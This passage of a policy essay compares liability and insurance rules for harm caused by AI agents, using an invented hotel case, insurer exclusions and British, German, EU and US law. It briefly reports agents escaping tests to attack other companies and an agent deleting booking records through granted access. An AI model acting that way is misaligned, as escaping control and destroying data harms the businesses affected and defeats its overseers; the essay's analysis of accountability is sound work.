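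Insurers have started to remove this accidental cover. In January 2026, the American body that drafts standard policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. According to Leung and colleagues, W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion that applies to policies for directors and professionals, and other insurers, including AIG and Cincinnati Financial, have filed their own. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusion forms. According to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional policies by November, and most customers had not checked their cover.

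Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a learning system able to create "content or responses", which could include an agent that moves money or steers a forklift. It is also debatable whether an injury arose out of AI if a warehouse manager follows an AI-written rota and an exhausted worker then drops a pallet on a visitor.

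In August, cyber insurers including QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies after several AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Most insurers were clarifying how existing cover applied to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE's head of cyber described AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".

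That is reassuring for a company whose agent lets in a hacker, but less so for the company that hosts the hotel's bookings. Its agent deleted the records using access the company had given it, so no one broke in. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may decide that cyber insurance doesn't cover a costly decision by an agent working as designed. Some are also discussing exclusions for failures that affect many customers at once.

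A few companies now sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has backed guarantees of AI systems' performance since 2018. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million the following January. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover. Either limit would easily cover the hotel's £60,000, but both are tiny compared with the losses from a failure shared by a million agents.

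Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. Where insurers had taken a visible position, 52.7% of the combinations were covered, 19.7% were excluded and the rest were unclear. The share covered is probably too high, because the researchers relied largely on marketing material rather than the contracts. They found no product that covered the combined losses when one model's failure hits many insurers' customers, and no published claims data for the new AI policies. A companion study found that seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's performance, which appeared in none of the study's 3,054 recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat.

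Insurers can protect themselves from shared failures by excluding losses that start in the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. But this exclusion would defeat the purpose of a first-payer rule. Before paying the hotel, the insurer would have to work out whether the mistake came from the model or from the agent builder's instructions, which is the kind of argument the 2018 Act spares the cyclist. Parliament would therefore have to restrict exclusions in any compulsory policy for agents, as it did for cars. Insurers would then need another way to limit their losses, such as a cap on the total they pay after a single fault.

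### Would insurers make agents safer?

Some of the new insurers inspect agents before covering them. AIUC links its policy to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires safeguards against false answers and technical tests that agents must pass every quarter. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

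Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could become effective private safety regulators, since they lose money when their customers cause harm. Insurers have played this role before. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that might start fires, and its mark later became, in practice, a condition of getting insurance. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers began studying old claims to find out what was killing patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices got premium discounts of 15% to 25%, and deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in that period, so insurance explains only part of the decline.

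Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm. For years, many insurers relied on annual questionnaires, which customers often answered wrongly. When competition was fierce, an insurer that insisted on better security risked losing the customer to one that didn't. Insurance can also encourage crime, because a hacker may expect an insured company to pay a ransom. Insurers have sometimes helped customers to hide information that could have been used against them in court.

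In reply, the report points out that the best quarter of large American cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. It attributes part of the gap to better security among their customers. That may be true, but an insurer can also lower that share by choosing safer customers or charging more, and neither makes anyone safer. A German survey found that losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, against 250% across the economy, but businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

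An insurer's incentive to prevent harm also ends at the policy limit. If AIUC has promised a customer up to $50 million, it loses no more from a $5 billion disaster than from a $50 million one. Its standard may be good at preventing wrong refunds and deleted files, which cause most claims, but AIUC has little reason to pay for research into rare catastrophes. Because AIUC both sets the test and sells the insurance, it may also be tempted to make the test easier to win customers. Having to pay claims discourages this, but only weakly until large claims arrive.

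Insurers could therefore help a public regulator but not replace one. They see claims from many companies and can reward good practice with a discount well before Parliament could legislate. The regulator should have access to those claims and should still decide which agents are too dangerous to use, whatever premium their owners are willing to pay.

### When the loss is too large

Governments already share some risks that private insurers will not bear alone. After IRA bombings in London, reinsurers withdrew from terrorism cover, and in 1993 the British government and insurers set up a pool called Pool Re. Each insurer pays claims up to a set amount, the pool pays above that, and the Treasury lends the pool money if it runs out. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers abruptly excluded terrorism, and major building projects in the United States stopped because lenders required terrorism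 cover. The US government then created a scheme similar to Pool Re.

Similarly, after one expensive shared AI failure, businesses that depend on agents might find that every insurer had added an exclusion at the next renewal. A pool agreed in advance would keep cover available, but it would need a clear rule for when public money starts to cover claims. A minister can certify that a bombing was an act of terrorism, but establishing that 40,000 bad transactions came from one fault in one model would take good logs and probably months of work. Leung and colleagues expect a government scheme to appear last, after contracts, mutual funds and private reinsurance pools, because no AI disaster has yet forced anyone to create one.

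Nuclear law goes further. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 makes the operator of a British nuclear site liable for injury and damage without proof of fault, and victims generally cannot sue the operator's suppliers. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, only one company has to buy the main liability insurance, and victims know whom to claim against. The law also caps the operator's liability.

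The American system for insuring nuclear accidents, under the Price-Anderson Act, has three layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs both. Because operators share the losses in the middle layer, each has a reason to care how its competitors run their reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspectorate, and Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then declined sharply. They suggest that the leading AI developers could insure one another in a similar way.

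One objection to capping liability is that it weakens a developer's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a £10 billion loss, and the law caps its liability at £1 billion. The expected harm is £10 million a year, but the developer would pay only £1 million of that on average. A safety measure that removed the risk for £5 million a year would prevent more harm than it cost, but the developer would save money by leaving it out.

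Defenders of caps can fairly reply that bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover. An agent builder with £2 million can't pay £10 billion in damages, even if it is liable for that much, and compulsory insurance up to a cap would give its victims more than they would get now. That argument is much weaker for the largest developers, which could pay far more than £1 billion.

The government could remove most of the subsidy by charging for its share of the risk. In the example, a fair charge would be £9 million a year. It would fall to zero if the developer adopted the £5 million safety measure, so the developer would save money by adopting it. But the government would have to estimate the same unknown probability as insurers, and developers would lobby for a low figure. It would be safer to start with a high cap, make the industry cover a large amount of any loss before taxpayers pay,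 and give inspectors access to the models as a condition of the guarantee. Channelling should not protect a careless deployer. If the hosting company leaves its only backup within the agent's reach, whoever compensates the hotel should still be able to recover some of the money from the hosting company.

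## Would another rule assign responsibility better?

Making an insurer pay first is one way to deal with a loss that nobody caused carelessly, but lawyers have proposed several others for AI agents. The law could make the developer pay even if it was careful, treat the agent like an employee, or let victims sue the agent itself.

An invented case makes these proposals easier to compare. A hotel uses an AI agent to run its lights and heating. The agent's developer trained and built it, runs it on its own servers, and has sold it to 400 hotels. After three years without a serious mistake, the agent wrongly registers a staircase as empty and switches off the lights while a guest is walking down. She falls and suffers a brain injury that a court would value at £2 million. The developer had tested the agent properly and the hotel had supervised it sensibly, so neither was careless, and under present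 British law the guest would probably get no compensation.

### What should the rule achieve?

A good rule would get the guest paid quickly and give somebody a reason to prevent the next fall, without using much of the money on experts or driving useful agents off the market. These aims conflict because working out who could best have prevented the fall takes expensive evidence, and a company that must pay for every accident may decide not to sell the agent at all.

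The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent that kind of accident at the lowest cost. Suppose a motion sensor on the stairs costs £500 per hotel, and an equally good software check costs the developer £80,000. Spread over 400 hotels, the software check costs £200 per hotel, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. If only 40 hotels used the agent, the check would cost £2,000 per hotel and the sensors would be cheaper. Nobody can do this sum reliably after every accident, so Parliament has to guess which party can usually prevent each kind of accident at the lowest cost.

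The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a firm too poor to pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. If the developer has only £200,000, a £2 million accident costs it no more than a £200,000 one. Compulsory insurance helps, provided the insurer charges riskier firms more.

### Making the developer pay

The American law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for the developers of advanced AI. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, the risks that developers impose on other people. Negligence law deals with it only partly. He explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that American law does not count withholding a system among the reasonable precautions a company should have taken.

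One £2 million accident in 1,200 hotel-years of using the hotel agent works out at about £1,670 per hotel per year, though a single accident is a poor basis for a rate. If the agent saves each hotel £3,000 a year in energy, the savings exceed the cost of accidents. If it saves £1,000, they don't, but the hotels will keep using it as long as injured guests bear that cost.

Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In an example from Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, someone hit by rubble from a neighbour's blasting gets compensation even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions. Running a hotel's lights isn't abnormally dangerous, so the guest could rely on strict liability only if a statute imposed it.

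The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would make developers pay for harm caused by their AI, however careful they had been. This would apply if the AI did something that would have been negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human had done it. There are exceptions if the user, or a company that modified the AI, intended the conduct or carelessly caused it. The developer would also have a complete defence if it proved that the AI met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

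A porter who switched off the lights without checking the stairs would probably have been careless, so the developer would owe the guest £2 million. If even a careful porter would have thought the stairs were empty, the developer would owe her nothing. The bill is therefore closer to an employer's liability for its staff than to the rule on blasting, and its test is much like that of the imaginary driver in Britain's 2024 Act. A similar New York bill, summarised in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), covers only models that cost over $100 million to train, and only injuries to people who were not using the AI. It was in committee in January 2026.

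One objection is that the developer cannot see each hotel's stairs. If the developer pays for every fall that nobody carelessly caused, the hotel has less reason to fit a sensor. The developer could charge more to hotels without sensors, but it would need to know something about the buildings.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung accept liability but give it a smaller role, mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Part of their case is easy to accept, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and some harms would bankrupt any company. Weil replies that companies should pay for the risk of such harms before they happen. In smaller cases, courts would add punitive damages if the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of a disaster too large to pay for. He would also require more insurance for systems with more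 dangerous capabilities.

He concedes that this works badly if disasters come without smaller accidents first. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a disaster much less likely. The plan has a further problem in England, where courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow kinds of case.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that software has no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape those rules by using it. They would judge the AI's behaviour by objective standards and hold the people behind it responsible, so that a business does not owe less care because it has replaced a human with a machine.

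That principle seems to favour the guest. If a porter had carelessly switched off the lights, the hotel would have been liable for him, so it should be liable for the agent that does his job. But the essay also describes the duty as one of reasonable care in designing, training and using AI, and on that reading she loses. Its main example, in which a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, supports the same reading. Ayres and Balkin compare the developer to the designer of a defective product, and ask whether the developer was negligent in designing and training the model. They say the standard might be negligence or strict liability, so the hardest case remains unresolved.

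Applying the law on human agents to AI can also discourage supervision. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal has, so a business could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. He would instead consider each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it, which combines Calabresi's point with Shavell's. Here the test probably favours suing the developer, if it has the money, but doesn't settle whether a careful developer should pay.

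Kolt also doubts that the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits such unpredictable software. One answer, given in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is that after so many published incidents, deployers ought to know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and do things nobody can reverse. That may make the harm foreseeable, but a hotel that took reasonable care would still not be negligent.

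A standard of care can also have unintended effects. Kolt suggests that if specialised agents had to meet a higher standard than general ones, rich developers might stop making specialised agents and leave the market to smaller firms with less reliable products.

Identifying the principal is a more basic difficulty. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, so agency law's assumption of a two-party relationship does not hold. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that present agency law lacks adequate tools but would adapt it rather than abandon it. For compensation, a simple adaptation might be enough. Parliament could make the business that deployed the agent liable for it as an employer is for an employee, and let that business claim a contribution from the other parties.

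### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has extended product liability instead. Its revised directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that software and AI systems count as products, and that producers are strictly liable for defects, including those that arise from what a system learns after deployment. If a company withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes a defect.

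In a country that has adopted the directive, the guest would have a good claim against the developer. If the developer was outside the EU, she could usually sue its importer or European representative. She would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the developer would answer that the agent makes fewer mistakes than hotel staff.

An English judge rejected a similar argument under the older European rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a claim by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. He held that the blood was defective because the public did not expect it to be infected, and that it did not matter whether anyone could have avoided the risk. Later English judges have been more willing to weigh a product's risks against its benefits, so the guest could not be certain of winning.

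The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people who sue in negligence over AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. The directive would not have helped the guest, because the presumption connected a company's fault to the harm, and here there was no fault.

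A US Senate bill also relies on product liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for defective design and failure to warn, and deployers for substantially modifying an AI system or deliberately misusing it. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that a deployer could ask to be dropped from the case if the developer was available and solvent. That condition is a sensible response to Shavell's problem because it keeps the deployer in the case when the developer has no money.

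### The German keeper

Germany did not need to create a first payer for self-driving cars, because section 7 of its Road Traffic Act already makes a vehicle's keeper pay for injury and property damage caused by the vehicle's operation, without proof of fault. The keeper is the person who runs the vehicle for their own benefit and decides how to use it. Only an extraordinary outside event excuses them. This liability does not depend on a driver's mistake, so it also applies when there is no driver. The Act normally limits compensation for injuries to €5 million per accident, but doubles the limit when an automated driving system caused the harm. Keepers must be insured, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

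Applied to AI agents, the rule would make the hotel pay. The guest could easily identify the hotel, and she would only have to prove that its agent turned the lights off. The rule is weak on Calabresi's test because the hotel cannot retrain the agent. Supporters could answer that hotels would demand better terms or buy a safer product. A large chain could do that, but a family guesthouse has to accept whatever the developer offers.

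An AI agent's keeper is also harder to identify than a car's. A car's keeper is usually the person named on its registration, but AI agents have no equivalent register.

### Suing the agent itself

Probably the best argument for giving AI legal personality is that it could supply the wrongdoer that vicarious liability lacks when software causes the harm. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) presents personality as a practical response to actions that existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute to developers, operators or users. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), published by Google DeepMind, would separate the rights and duties that usually come together, so that an AI that makes contracts could be sanctioned without having every other right a person has.

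An agent with legal personality may not have enough money to compensate the people it harms. If the agent had £50,000 and only the agent were liable, the guest would collect £50,000 and bear the other £1.95 million herself, while the developer would keep its profits. The Law Commission has asked whether the owners of such systems should have limited liability, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It also asked whether a court should compare an AI with a reasonable professional, when the AI may be better than a human at some things and worse at others.

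Parliament could require each agent to carry £2 million of insurance, but then the insurance would compensate the guest and legal personality would add little. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude that attributing an AI's conduct to people has the same practical effect as giving the AI legal personality, without the moral implications.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes a historical argument against legal personality for AI, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they act through human officeholders whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. An AI with personality alone would have no representative, no assets and no mechanism for stopping it. She tested five liability doctrines and found that all fail when nobody can identify the developer or the deployer.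 Her alternative, which borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars, includes registration, proof of financial responsibility and a power to suspend the agent.

British financial law has an intermediate arrangement, the authorised unit trust. This type of investment fund has its own pool of assets and a licensed manager but no corporate personality. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) suggests classifying advanced agents as a new kind of regulated trust, with a licensed company in charge and money set aside for sanctions. Whether this helped the guest would depend on how much money was set aside and whether victims could claim it.

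### Paying from a fund

New Zealand largely abandoned lawsuits for accidental injury in 1974. A public scheme funded by levies and taxes pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings, whoever was at fault. People it covers generally cannot sue for compensation. The guest would get help without anyone having to examine the agent, though she would probably receive less than a court would award.

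A fund for AI injuries alone would be cheaper, but it would bring back the argument about causation, because the fund would have to decide whether an AI was responsible. Britain's scheme for vaccine injuries has this problem, and most applicants fail, usually because the assessors do not accept that the vaccine caused the disability. The scheme pays people severely disabled by certain vaccines a fixed £120,000, which would cover 6% of the guest's loss.

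Funds also do little to prevent accidents if careful and careless companies pay the same levy. The levy could rise with each company's claims, as insurance premiums do, although a new company would have no claims record. A fund seems most useful as a last resort for victims of agents that nobody can trace, much as the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured drivers.

### Safety laws that leave out the victim

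California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but these laws do not specify who must compensate victims. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main duties under the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits required in Illinois.

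| British monitoring of self-driving cars | Nearest equivalent in the state laws |
|---|---|
| Ministers set safety principles | Developers publish their own safety frameworks |
| Companies report incidents to the regulator | Reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Officials check vehicles in use | Independent audits every year in Illinois, from 2028 |
| False safety information can lead to prison | Financial penalties in California and New York |
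| Government authorises vehicles and can suspend them | No equivalent in California or New York |

The states have therefore adopted a good part of Britain's reporting system but little of its power to intervene. Their laws also cover far fewer accidents. California's is aimed at catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so it would not cover one person's fall on a hotel staircase. New York's duties apply to large developers with annual revenue over $500 million, and the company behind a hotel agent may be much smaller.

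These laws could still help some victims indirectly. If a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, a claimant will find it easier to prove carelessness. This does not help the guest, because the developer in her case was careful.

### Copying the British scheme directly

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from Interface, proposes applying lessons from the British vehicle scheme to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, the user supervises closely and would remain mostly liable. Developers would bear more of the responsibility as autonomy increases, up to level five, where the agent works with minimal human involvement. Insurers would pay victims promptly and then recover the money from the responsible party.

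Interface acknowledges that users who expect to escape liability may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. Nobody authorises AI agents the way the government will authorise self-driving cars, so Interface would keep users responsible for choosing an agent sensibly. It also accepts that how to measure autonomy is unsolved.

The levels match the British Acts less closely than the brief suggests. Liability under the 2018 Act depends on whether the car was driving itself, not on a scale, and the 2024 Act does not make the developer guilty of the driver's offences. If the hotel's manager had set the lighting times and the agent had chosen when to depart from them, the two companies could argue for months over whether the agent was at level three or four, and the guest should not have to wait for the answer. The levels would do less harm in the later dispute between the insurer and the developer.

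In *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems*, Stamp proposes extending the 2024 Act's structure to other autonomous systems, including weapons. She worries that technology companies gain influence over the officials who investigate them, and thinks it safer to set everyone's responsibilities before an accident. Her model has an authorised company, a user with immunity, a clear transition between the two, and an independent investigator. *Embodied AI* (2025) similarly recommends an equivalent of the authorised self-driving entity for robots.

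The clear transition of control is the part least likely to work for software agents. A car's log can show when a person took the wheel, but a hotel manager and an agent may both adjust the same lights all day, with no single moment when control passes from one to the other.

### Who pays the £2 million?

The table assumes that a careful porter would have checked the stairs, that the developer can pay, and that each proposal applies in Britain as its supporters intend.

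| Rule | Who bears the £2 million | What the guest must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Present British law | Probably the guest | Carelessness |
| Rhode Island bill | Developer | That a human doing the same would have been careless |
| Ayres and Balkin, if reasonable care is enough | Guest | Carelessness by the hotel or developer |
| Ayres and Balkin, if the hotel answers as an employer | Hotel | That the agent fell below the standard for an employee |
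| Kolt's test | Probably the developer if care is no defence, otherwise the guest | Depends on the standard chosen |
| Revised EU directive | Probably the developer | That a defect caused the fall |
| Withdrawn EU directive | Guest | Carelessness |
| German keeper rule | Hotel's insurer | That the agent caused the fall |
| Legal personality, with £50,000 | Agent pays £50,000 and the guest bears the rest | That the agent fell below the required standard |
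| New Zealand's fund | The fund pays much of it and the guest bears the rest | That she had an accident |
| American state safety laws | Guest | They give her no claim |
| Rule modelled on the 2018 Act | Hotel's insurer | That the agent caused the fall |

None of these rules would much help a business that lost only money, because even strict liability does not by itself cover pure economic loss.

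The German and British rules are the best liability rules for the guest, because she has the least to prove and an insurer pays. They are weaker on prevention. If nobody was careless and the agent does not count as a defective product, the hotel's insurer can recover nothing from the developer, even though the developer could prevent the next fall most cheaply.

Parliament could fix this by combining two of the rules. The hotel's insurer would pay the guest, and could then recover the money from the developer by showing that a human who did the same thing would have been careless, as in the Rhode Island bill. The hotel would bear a share if it had ignored an obvious precaution. *Acting with AI* (2026) supports a similar division. It would generally base liability on how the human and the AI planned and acted together, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when that evidence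 is missing. Two companies with logs and lawyers can afford to investigate this, and the guest could be paid before they start.

The combination would cost developers more than the present law does, and a small developer might not be able to pay £2 million. It would need its own insurance, so the hotels would pay twice for some of the same risk, through their premiums and through the price of the agent.
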